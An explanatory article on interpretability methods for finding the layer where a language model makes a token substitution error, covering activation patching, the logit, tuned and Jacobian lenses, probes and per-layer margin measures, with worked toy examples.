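# Locating the layer where a language model goes wrong on a word

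## What is a token substitution error, and what does it mean to locate one?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or some blank space. The software around the model picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers, usually a few dozen, and every layer contributes to every token. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have built tools to find the layer where the computation went wrong when a model writes a wrong word, though defining what that means takes some care.

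The Python function wait_for used to accept a parameter named loop, which a later release removed. A model that learned from older code still passes the parameter. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to repair code models, uses this failure as its running example. Where the function call should end, the right token is a closing parenthesis, but the model ranks a comma above it, and the obsolete parameter follows the comma. The resulting code is readable Python but fails when run against the current library.

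In a *token substitution error*, the model ranks a wrong token above the right one at a given position, while the surrounding text stays fluent. The fluency condition excludes breakdowns in which the model produces gibberish. In this example, the comma is wrong only because of what has to come after it. The token that a reader would point to as the mistake (here, "loop") can come later than the token where the model first went wrong.

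Some researchers also use "substitution" for a change that the experimenter deliberately makes to the prompt. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, paired 677 school mathematics problems with variants that had other character names or another number format ("5 dollars" for "$5"). They counted a flip whenever a model solved the original and failed on the variant. Flips occurred on 28.8 per cent of the pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, 33.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B and 45.1 per cent for Mistral-7B. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, changed spellings instead, with typos, scanning errors and words that sound alike. A changed word in the prompt need not be an error, since "5 dollars" is as good as "$5". The change is the cause, and the token substitution error is its effect somewhere in the output. A model that writes out its working can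 go wrong well before it states the answer. Han and colleagues looked inside the models only at the answer, and they acknowledge that the damage may show at earlier steps.

### Which token is the right one?

A token can only be called wrong by comparison with a right one, the *reference token*. The simplest way to choose a reference token is to ask a question with a known answer. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) collected 42 places, such as Illinois, whose most populous city is not the capital. They compared the probabilities of the first token of the capital (Springfield) and the first token of the most populous city (Chicago). On average, GPT-2, the smallest model they tested, ends up favouring the most populous city, while Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favours the capital.

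In a long answer, the first departure from the reference affects everything the model writes after it. Gu and colleagues therefore use *teacher forcing*. They feed the model the reference solution token by token, regardless of what it would have written, and record which token it ranks first at each position. This lets them assess each prediction after a correct beginning. However, most programs can be written correctly in several ways, so comparing the model's predictions with one solution will count some harmless alternatives as failures.

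When an experimenter changes a prompt, the reference token can come from the *clean run*, the same model's run on the original prompt. The *changed run* is then the run being examined. Han and colleagues require the clean answer to be correct, but the method does not depend on this. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in" in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that teaches these techniques to non-experts. They copy part of the model's internal state from the first run into the second and check whether the second now outputs "Paris". "Paris" is the reference token because it is the target of the comparison, even though it is false of the Colosseum.

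A reference can also come from another version of the model. The usual case is *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a copy that uses an average of 5.70 bits per parameter instead of 16. The original model answered 15 prompts, and the copy then received each answer by teacher forcing. If the copy had written its own answers, one early difference would have changed all the text after it, making it impossible to tell which later differences came directly from the quantisation. The copy ranked a different token first at 124 of the 6,531 positions (1.9 per cent).

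Helcig and colleagues describe all 124 substitutions as minor variations of style that don't change the facts, but their method doesn't seem able to establish this. The substitutions include "instructions" for "genetic" and "of" for a full stop, and because teacher forcing immediately restored the original's token, no one saw how the copy would have continued the sentence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models and warns that fidelity to the original is not the same as accuracy on tasks, since the copy may be right where the original was wrong. Some differences also mean very little. In Felicio's runs, which used a 16-bit number format, the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores at a median of 1.16 per cent of steps, and at those steps the slightest disturbance determines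 which token is chosen.

Differences can also matter when no word is wrong. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), the full-precision and quantised models diverge most at tokens that start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and heavier quantisation makes the reasoning longer. The comparison can also be between models that are not copies of each other, as in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), which compares a base model with a stronger reasoning model that shares its vocabulary.

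### A different token need not be a different word

All these comparisons are between tokens, but different sequences of tokens can spell the same string. A vocabulary may contain "unbelievable" as one entry and also "un", "bel" and "ievable". The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts a given string the same way. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls the result the canonical tokenisation. A model generating text can produce the same string from a different sequence of tokens.

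In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) put 5 per cent of the content words of news articles in brackets and instructed models to replace those words and leave the rest alone. They ran more than 11,000 replacements on open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 270 million to 30 billion parameters, and sorted the results into three classes: Unchanged (same token, same word), Replaced (a new word) and Different (new token numbers that spell the old word). In one Different case, token 66917, "unbelievable", came back as tokens 602, 8145 and 179086, which together spell the same word. They call these cases "phantom edits" and found them in every family. The edits persisted in the larger models. In Gemma3-4B, 72.2 per cent of them swapped one token for another, and the typical pair was a word with and without a leading space.

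Ayoobi and colleagues write that models "believe" they have made an edit, but the experiment does not test belief, and part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. A word right after an opening bracket has no space before it, while the same word in running text does, so adding or removing brackets can by itself change the word's token number. When they blocked the offending tokens, the Different class shrank to between 0 and 5 per cent and the models produced more real replacements. They take this as a sign of reasoning ability that the tokeniser had hidden, but blocking the tokens that spell a word also makes that word harder to write.

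*Broken Tokens?* (2025), however, tests models on text split into tokens in ways they did not see in training, and finds that stronger models tend to handle it better. It traces this robustness to instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. How much the split matters therefore depends on the model. In either case, anyone counting substitution errors should compare the decoded strings as well as the token numbers.

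### From tokens to scores

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studies Gemma-3-4B-it, in which each vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 34 layers. Every position in the text keeps its own vector throughout, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is the *residual stream*. We can picture the whole computation as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Locating an error means pointing to some part of this grid.

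Each layer has two sublayers. *Attention* moves information between positions: it adds to a position's vector a weighted mixture of material from that position and earlier ones, never from later ones. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how active the neuron is. Both sublayers work on a rescaled copy of the stream, and the rescaling is called *normalisation*. If h is the vector at some position and F is either sublayer, the update, as *RDQ* (2026), a paper on quantisation, writes it, is

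h_new = h + F(norm(h)).

After the last layer, the model normalises once more. In the models of Gu and colleagues, it divides h by its root mean square, s, and multiplies each component by a learned gain, g. The *unembedding* matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's score, or *logit*. *Softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable.

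The quantity that matters for a substitution error is the *margin*, the logit of the right token minus the logit of the wrong one. Written out (with ⊙ for multiplication component by component), it is

margin = (W_right − W_wrong) · (g ⊙ h) / s.

The model makes the error when the margin is negative. Gu and colleagues also count a case as a failure when the right token leads by less than 5 logits, reasoning that a differently worded prompt could reverse a small lead.

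Since h is a sum, the margin is also a sum, made up of each sublayer's direct contribution, in logits, for or against the right token. The sublayer with the most negative contribution may not be where the error began. An early layer may add something that favours neither token, which a later layer then converts into logits for the wrong one. The sum includes the whole effect in the later layer's contribution. Much of the difficulty in locating errors comes from such indirect effects.

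Sometimes the error does not come from any layer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that serves its Claude models. One fault gave high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so a few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Another caused the routine that selects the most probable tokens to occasionally drop the top one. The models' weights were not at fault, so a search through their layers would not have found the cause.

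### Three meanings of "the layer responsible"

Labiosa and colleagues point out that even if the fault lies in the model, "which layer is responsible" can mean three things. They measured all three in Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Locating the error can mean finding the layer where the internal states of the clean and changed runs differ most. For each layer, Labiosa and colleagues average the clean run's vectors over all positions, do the same for the changed run, and compute 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages. They call the result *sensitivity*. It is 0 if the averages point the same way and grows as they diverge.

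Locating the error can mean finding the layer where restoring the state corrects the output, which they call *causality*. They take problems that the model solves in the clean version but fails in the changed one, rerun the changed version with one layer's state copied from the clean run, and count how many answers become correct. This is called activation patching.

Locating an error can also mean finding the layer at which a repair works. To find it, the researchers freeze the model, attach small trainable add-ons called adapters to a window of five neighbouring layers, train the adapters on corrupted problems, and measure how much accuracy on such problems rises.

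The three did not pick out the same layers in these models, and the formula for the margin suggests why. Two states can differ a great deal in directions that neither the unembedding nor any later layer responds to, and then the difference is harmless. A repair only has to add enough to the stream to make the margin positive, and it may be able to do that at a layer where nothing went wrong. Repairing an error at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the error began there.

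Interventions also let us define where an error is. An error is *localised* if an intervention at one layer or a few layers can reverse it. It is *distributed* if no single-layer intervention reverses it but a valid joint intervention on many layers does. A localised error may have more than one location, since intervening at any one of several layers may be enough to reverse it. Quantised copies are a likely source of distributed errors because every layer adds its own rounding error. *RDQ* writes the copy's residual stream as the original's plus the sum of the errors from all the layers below.

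Han and colleagues use similar terms for models rather than single errors. They call a model's failures localised if single-layer patching recovers more than half of them. If it recovers less than a tenth, they call the failures distributed, or "entangled" when the MLP sublayers matter more than attention. They do not name the cases in between. Their criteria do not require a joint intervention, which is a gap because when no single layer restores the right token, the error may have many sources, the patching procedure may not work on that model, or the cause may lie where the procedure cannot reach. Labiosa and colleagues guard against a faulty procedure by patching every layer at once, and they treat a model's results as confirmed only if this *identity patch* recovers at least 80 per cent of the failures.

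*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports a case where patching the residual stream seems unable to reach the cause of a discrepancy. Models usually keep a cache of what attention needs from earlier tokens, and rounding makes a run with the cache differ slightly from a run without it. In all three models tested, patching every layer of the residual stream together failed to undo the difference. For Gemma the average recovery was −2.88 per cent, slightly worse than no patching. The paper places the cause in the cache itself, which these patches don't change, so the discrepancy is neither localised nor distributed.

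## How can a middle layer be read as a word, and when does the reading mislead?

Patching takes a separate run of the model for each layer tested, whereas one ordinary run produces the vectors of all the layers, so researchers often begin by reading those vectors. A vector from the middle of the model has as many numbers as one from the end, so we can put it directly through the final normalisation and the unembedding and see which tokens score highest. This method, called the *logit lens*, first appeared in a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020). *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) later packaged it for newer models such as Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

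### The logit lens

Because the residual stream is a running sum, we can write the model's output in terms of any middle state. If h_k is the vector that enters layer k, F_k is everything that this layer adds to it, and L is the last layer, then

final logits = W norm( h_k + F_k(h_k) + F_(k+1)(h_(k+1)) + … + F_L(h_L) ).

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, obtain the logit lens by setting every F in this sum to zero:

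logit lens(h_k) = W norm(h_k).

Softmax turns the result into probabilities as usual. The lens shows what the model would output at this position if we skipped the remaining layers. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as approximating those layers by the identity.

In a toy model with invented numbers, vectors have two components, there is no normalisation, and the three tokens in the vocabulary have the unembedding rows Paris (1, 0), Rome (0, 1) and "the" (−1, −1). If the state after a middle layer is (2, 1), its dot products with these rows give logits of 2 for Paris, 1 for Rome and −3 for "the", and softmax gives Paris 73 per cent and Rome 27 per cent. A later layer then adds (−1, 2), which changes the state to (1, 3) and the logits to 1, 3 and −4, so Rome has 88 per cent. If Paris was the right answer, its logit margin over Rome has fallen from 1 to −2, and the later layer caused the whole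 drop of 3.

*interpreting GPT* applied the lens to the 48-layer version of GPT-2. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, and later ones gave words of the right part of speech. After that the guesses improved, and they often stopped changing well before the last layer. After "model with 175", a middle layer's best guess was "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma. The text continued with "billion".

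It is a little surprising that this works. The same post points out that a network could do exactly GPT-2's computation while each layer also rotated the previous layer's vector arbitrarily. All the information would survive, but the unembedding would turn the middle vectors into gibberish. The post gives two reasons why real transformers mostly avoid this, though neither guarantees it. Each layer adds to its input, so it can easily leave a direction unchanged. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

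### Why early layers and some models read badly

To add the rotation to the toy model, let the middle state be (−1, 2) and let the remaining layers turn every vector a quarter turn clockwise. For this state, that means adding (3, −1), so the final state is (2, 1) and the model answers Paris with 73 per cent. At the middle layer, the logit lens gives Rome 91 per cent. The model is working correctly. At that layer "Paris" lies along a direction that the unembedding assigns to Rome, and training fitted the unembedding only to the vectors that come out of the last layer. Someone searching for errors could easily take the Rome reading for a mistake that a later layer corrected.

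Belrose and colleagues found several ways in which middle states differ from final ones. The vector each layer adds has a nonzero average, so a middle state lacks a constant offset that the unembedding may depend on. A few components vary enormously at some layers but not at others. Even without those components, the correlations among the rest differ more between layers that are further apart. These differences bias the lens, so that, averaged over a lot of text, it gives certain tokens more probability than the model does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was 4 or 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits.

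The lens works worse on some models than on others. On Belrose and colleagues' example text, it gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even in a version that kept the model's last layer in place. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the token it ranked first was often the *input* token at more than half of the layers. In GPT-2, by contrast, the middle layers had almost never resembled the input. These measurements don't fully explain why the models differ. Training rewards a correct final output, not legible middle layers, so perhaps we should expect legibility to vary.

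A second problem with early layers is that the model may not have formed its prediction yet. *Darkness Visible* (2026) helps separate the two problems by comparing the logit lens with a trained lens (described below) on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. After the first layer, the logit lens ranked the correct token first 3.0 per cent of the time and the trained lens 9.0 per cent. After the seventh layer, the figures were 10.8 and 19.0 per cent, and after the last layer both were 39.0 per cent. The trained lens's linear correction therefore adds at most about eight points. The rest of the gap to 39.0 per cent reflects work that the layers had not yet done, or at least work whose results a linear correction cannot extract.

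The top token in a middle layer is often irrelevant to the question being studied. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), models judged news stories by answering A or B, but the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word rather than either letter. One remedy is to compare only the probabilities of A and B, which the study did as a check. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines prompts that forbid a word, tracked the forbidden word's probability through 28 layers. The probability stayed near zero for the first 22 layers, whether or not the model went on to write the word.

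A word can be present in a layer even when its reading is near zero. *interpreting GPT* gave GPT-2 a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it. At the second occurrence the model correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have carried it in some other form until then. The paper on *PatchLens* adds that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may lose its place later, so a high reading doesn't guarantee that the model will write that word.

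Finally, the lens outputs tokens, and many words are made of several. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracks only the first token of such a word. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that give way to a majority, takes the first token of each content word in a name and keeps the best rank among them. With either method, a reading of "New" would fit New York and New Delhi equally well.

### Normalising twice

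Normalising the last layer's vector twice can ruin a reading without producing an error message. Common software libraries return a list of the vectors from every layer, and the last one has already gone through the final normalisation. A program that treats all the vectors alike normalises it again.

Applying the final normalisation twice can change which token leads, because each pass multiplies every component by a learned gain. Dividing the vector by its length a second time has no such effect. Take the toy state (2, 1) with gains of 1 and 1.5. Applying the gains once gives (2, 1.5), up to a common factor, so Paris leads. Applying them twice gives (2, 2.25), so Rome leads.

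Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a study of factual errors, report that an earlier version of their work contained this mistake. To measure its effect, they compared the lens's top token with the model's actual top token on 50 questions per model. In five Qwen3 base models, the two agreed at rates of 0.00 to 0.34 with the double normalisation and 0.98 to 1.00 after the correction. In eight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, the rates were 0.16 to 0.88 before and 0.96 to 1.00 after. The earlier version had also divided the models into two kinds according to why they failed, and this division partly followed model family. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew that conclusion, but they had also changed their prompts, so they cannot attribute the earlier result to the double normalisation alone.

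The mistake is especially misleading when trying to locate an error. It distorts the last entry but not the middle layers, so it can look as if the last layer discarded the right word. The mistake is easy to catch because the lens should reproduce the model's actual output at the last layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* checks this for every prompt.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' answer to drift and bias is to learn a correction for each layer. Their *tuned lens* multiplies the middle vector by a matrix A_k and adds a vector b_k before the usual reading:

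tuned lens(h_k) = W norm(A_k h_k + b_k).

The vector b_k supplies what the later layers would have added on average, and the matrix A_k translates the directions used at layer k into those used at the end. In the rotated toy model, training would fit A_k to the quarter turn, so the reading would be Paris.

The model itself stays frozen, including W. Training adjusts only A_k and b_k, so as to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

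KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ),

averaged over a large amount of text. The sum runs over all the tokens v in the vocabulary, p is the model's final distribution, and q is the distribution from the lens. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and it becomes large when q gives little probability to a token that p favours. The target is the model's own output, right or wrong, and never the true next word, which removes the incentive for the lens to learn things that the model doesn't know. Training starts from the identity matrix, so an untrained tuned lens is just a logit lens, and it lasts 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

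In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better. A tuned lens also works on models closely related to the one it was fitted to. Belrose and colleagues fitted one lens to LLaMA-13B and another to Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from LLaMA-13B, and then used both to read Vicuna. On general text, the LLaMA lens's predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's real output than the Vicuna lens's predictions. On conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

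The matrix holds most of a lens's parameters, because its number of entries is the square of the vector's length. For Llama-3.3-70B, one lens per layer would take 5.4 billion parameters. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, restrict each matrix to the identity plus the product of two thin matrices, which removes about 98 per cent of the parameters for this model. This let them fit 482 lenses to it, covering attention and MLP activations as well as the residual stream, and compare trained lenses with the plain logit lens at three model sizes.

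The plain lens was adequate on GPT-2 for finding the parts of the model that promote toxic words and for choosing a layer at which to insert a missing fact, but it did worse on larger models. Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked all the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) by how many toxic words a lens found in their output. The rank correlation between the plain and the trained lens was 0.73 on GPT-2, 0.12 on Llama-3-8B and 0.02 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The lenses disagreed less on the largest model than 0.02 suggests, because most heads contribute almost nothing, so their order is largely noise, and both lenses picked out the same five strongest heads.

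The trained lens also pointed to a better layer than the plain lens at 8 billion parameters, when the insertion was four times its normal strength. Inserting at that layer achieved 61 per cent of the greatest possible gain, compared with 34 per cent at the last layer, where the plain lens pointed. At normal strength, the last layer was the best choice.

Of these measurements, *prediction depth*, the layer after which the top token no longer changes, is the most relevant to locating errors. Even on GPT-2, the plain lens came within one layer of the full tuned lens on only 45 per cent of the examples, and the depths under the two lenses were uncorrelated. Trained lenses that need less compute than the full tuned lens came within one layer of it on 69 to 77 per cent of the examples. On Llama-3-8B, they did so on only 31 to 38 per cent, and prediction depth was on average four to five layers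 earlier under the full tuned lens. A statement such as "the model settles on its answer at layer 20" therefore means little without the name of the lens.

The tuned lens has another weakness, which comes from its training objective. If a middle state regularly leads to some output, the lens can learn to show that output, even though the state represents an intermediate step. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this objection. On prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. The same tendency could mislead an error search. When the model is going to write the wrong word, that word is the training target, so the lens may show it at layers where the right word was still the stronger candidate.

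### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens* in 2026 to get around this problem. It asks how a small change to the middle vector would change the final one. A Jacobian is the matrix that answers such a question: its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which component i of the final vector changes when component j of the middle vector changes slightly. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) gives the definition as

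J_k = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_k,t.

The average runs over positions t, over every position t′ from t to the end of the text, and over thousands of prompts that resemble training data. The reading, as *Silent Dissent* writes it, is

Jacobian lens(h_k) = W norm(J_k h_k).

If J_k is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the rotated toy model the remaining layers are linear, so the Jacobian is the quarter turn and the lens correctly gives Paris 73 per cent. Real layers are nonlinear, and J_k is an average over many contexts, so the lens describes what a direction *usually* does to the output. Each model also needs its own matrix. *Silent Dissent* found that the published lens for Gemma came from the base model, and refitted it for the instruction-tuned version on 100 Wikipedia passages.

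Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens also picks up what a vector contributes to later tokens. Zahedi and colleagues show how large this effect can be in Gemma-3-4B-it, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. At the token "Dallas", the right state was among the Jacobian lens's top five words from about layer 7 of 34, but among the logit lens's only from layer 22. A wrong state never entered the top five under either lens. At the last token, where the model gives its answer, the gap was much smaller: the state appeared at layer 23 under the Jacobian lens and at layer 25 under the logit lens. The Jacobian lens was also only a layer or two ahead for answers that the model had formed before it wrote out any reasoning. It therefore helps most with finding words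 that later tokens will need, and less with a wrong word at a given position, unless the error started at an earlier token.

The lens also misses some words. Zahedi and colleagues gave the model lists of antonyms and translations, and at layer 4 the Jacobian lens ranked a word only about 200th, even at its own token, whereas it ranked countries first or second. The lens did worse on words with more dictionary senses ("flat" has 24, "decorative" has one). They suggest that averaging causes this, because a name has much the same effect in every context, while a word with many senses has no consistent effect until the context settles which sense applies. The vector still contained the word, since copying in the whole vector from a prompt with a different word changed the answer 80 to 88 per cent of the time. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that may help, which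 sorts a layer's vectors into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens works best within a certain range of layers.

The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens when a self-described beginner tried to repeat the method on GPT-2. They refitted the Jacobian lens for the small and medium versions and checked how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would eventually put first. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In the small model, the token's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 under the logit lens but was in the thousands at early layers under the Jacobian lens.

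That test favours the logit lens, since the Jacobian lens isn't meant to guess the next token. It is harder to explain why the Jacobian lens also lost on tokens one to five positions ahead, where it should have done better. Still, the fit used only 30 passages at first and 150 later, compared with roughly 1,000 in the original work, and changing a single setting improved the early ranks about twentyfold. The logit lens has also always worked unusually well on GPT-2. I don't expect the result to hold for Gemma or Qwen, and the small number of passages leaves some doubt about GPT-2 as well.

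The replication found that any lens can score well just by favouring common tokens. One version of the Jacobian lens, which kept only the largest 1 per cent of its entries, beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it had only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

### Lenses and probes

If we ignore normalisation, every lens scores a token by taking the dot product of the middle layer's vector with a direction. For the logit lens, the direction is the token's own row u in the unembedding. For the Jacobian lens it is J_kᵀu, and for the tuned lens it is A_kᵀu, with a constant added to the score. In the rotated toy model, J_kᵀu for Paris is (0, 1), which is the unembedding row for Rome. A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to predict a property from a layer's vector. A simple linear probe also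 uses a direction, but it learns that direction from the labels, without using the unembedding.

A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the vector, while a successful logit lens reading also shows that the information already lies in the direction that the output uses. The tuned lens falls between the two because it is in effect a probe that reads through the model's unembedding and uses the model's output as its labels.

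Probes can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Ruscio and Thompson trained a probe to pick out the right answer from other answers of the same kind, and trained a control the same way, but with a randomly chosen answer marked as right. On questions the models had failed, the control still "found" the right answer a third to a half as often as the real probe did. Reading methods also disagree about individual questions. Of the failed questions that either the logit lens or a trained lens marked as readable, both marked only 36 to 59 per cent.

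A lens or a probe can show that a word is readable in a layer, but not that the model uses it. In the Dallas prompts, "Texas" is readable at "Dallas" and later at the last token. Zahedi and colleagues used the Jacobian lens's directions to swap the state for another one at each place. After the swap at the city token, the model gave the new state's capital in 92 per cent of cases. After the swap at the last token, it did so in at most 8 per cent, and on the Dallas prompt itself it answered "California", the name of the new state. The model answers all these prompts correctly without a swap, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a readable but unused word accompanies an error.

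Pettyjohn and colleagues encountered the same problem in Llama-3-8B. Of the components they compared, MLP outputs showed the fewest toxic words under the lens, but editing them reduced toxicity the most.

For each lens, Pettyjohn and colleagues found the 16 directions at a layer that most affected its reading, then removed them from the model one at a time. The strongest removal shifted the model's output about a hundred times as much as removing random directions did. So the directions that most affect a lens's reading generally affect the model's output too, but this is an average over many texts and doesn't show that a lens is reliable for one word at one layer.

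### Choosing a lens

In fairly late layers, the logit lens is usually enough to tell which of two tokens the model favours at a given position. It needs no fitting, and you can check the code by comparing the lens's reading at the last layer with the model's output. Its readings deserve little trust in early layers or in a model on which nobody has tried it.

The tuned lens is safer than the plain lens for comparing the layer at which different models reach an answer, provided that every model's lens is fitted in the same way. Some models are easier to read than others with the plain lens, and this could be mistaken for a difference in where they reach an answer.

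The Jacobian lens suits questions about intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out and about words that will be needed at a later token. Zahedi and colleagues suggest first checking that the lens ranks the word highly at the word's own token. For properties that have no token of their own, such as whether a statement is true, the natural tool is a probe, together with a control trained on random labels.

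The choice changes again when the aim is to *edit* a vector. When Zahedi and colleagues pushed the last token's vector towards a chosen word along the logit lens direction, the word became the top prediction in at least 90 per cent of cases from layers 6 to 8 onwards. The Jacobian direction achieved this only from layers 22 to 30. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the logit lens and the tuned lens are of little use for interventions, which these results contradict for the logit lens. The Jacobian directions worked better for changing what later tokens pick up. Swapping one country for another at the country's own token produced the new country's capital in 73 per cent of cases with the Jacobian directions, and in 2 per cent with the logit lens directions at the same layer.

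## How do readings at every layer become a claim about one layer?

A lens turns one run of a 32-layer model into 32 rankings of the whole vocabulary. Anyone who claims that an error arose at layer 20 has used a rule to reduce those rankings to one layer, and different rules can give different layers for the same run.

### The margin at each layer

For a substitution error, the most direct summary is margin_k, the margin computed from a lens's logits at layer k instead of the model's final logits.

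The right token's logit needs to be compared with the wrong token's. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) proves that a change to the residual stream chosen to raise one token's logit can lower that token's margin over another. Suppose the right token's unembedding row is (1, 0) and the wrong token's is (2, 1). A layer that adds (1, 0) to the stream raises the right token's logit by 1 and the wrong token's by 2, so the right token's margin falls by 1.

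In this invented example, a six-layer model answers the original prompt correctly but makes error A after one change to the prompt and error B after another. The loss at a layer is the clean margin minus the changed margin, and the table shows how much each layer adds to the loss.

| Layer | Clean margin | Margin in A | Loss added in A | Margin in B | Loss added in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
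| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | −1.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

Both margins change sign at layer 5. In A, layer 5 adds 2.8 of the final loss of 4.4, or 64 per cent. In B, it adds only 32 per cent of the final loss of 3.4, and layer 4 adds the largest share, 41 per cent. A sign change alone therefore does not show whether the loss is concentrated in one layer or spread across several.

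Layer 4 in B is easy to miss because B's margin falls by only 0.1 there. The same layer raises the margin by 1.3 in the clean run, so most of the loss is a missing increase, which can only be found by comparing the two runs.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats the change in the margin from one layer to the next as that layer's contribution. This is slightly inaccurate, because the lens divides each layer's vector by its own root mean square. If a layer doubles the root mean square by writing in directions that neither token uses, a margin of 3.0 becomes 1.5, although the layer wrote nothing for or against either token. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) raised a similar worry about scale and repeated its lens measurements with a method that compares normalised outputs. The results differed only in size,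 which suggests the problem is minor in GPT-2 but doesn't show that it is minor in other models.

Real margins can also change sign several times. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions to mathematics problems in which the model wrote a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse. They recorded the layer where the written sign's lead was largest. When this peak came early, they also looked for the layer from which the lead stayed positive. In Qwen-2.5-72B, all the early peaks were at layer 0, before any layer had run, because the token at that position already favoured a minus. That lead then collapsed, and the lasting lead began only at 95 to 99 per cent of the model's depth, so the peak alone would have located these errors at the start of the model instead of near the end.

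### Difference in differences

The loss in the table is a difference between two margins, and each margin is a difference between two logits. Statisticians call such a quantity a *difference in differences*:

d_k = margin_k(clean) − margin_k(changed).

*PACT* (Lin, 2026), which presents a method for training models that answer with a single letter, proves the main advantage of this measure. An offset added equally to both runs' logits cancels because it contributes the same amount to both margins. Suppose a lens favours "Chicago" over "Springfield" by 2 logits whatever the prompt. This bias can move the layer at which either margin changes sign, but it doesn't change d_k. A bias that differs between the two runs doesn't cancel.

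A large d_k does not necessarily mean there was an error. Margins of 5 and 1 differ by 4 without an error, while margins of 1 and −1 differ by only 2 but include one. The right value also depends on how the prompts differ. In one of Lin's pairs, a customer asks for a correction either 6 or 9 days after a renewal, and the right answer changes because the limit is 7 days. A model that uses this fact should have a large d at the last layer. If the prompts differ only in saying "5 dollars" instead of "$5", d should be near zero.

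*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) compares paired prompts in the same way but subtracts probabilities instead of logits. Probabilities compress large leads. With only two tokens, a lead of 10 logits gives a difference in probability above 0.999, and a lead of 5 still gives about 0.99, so a layer that halves a 10-logit lead would seem to do almost nothing.

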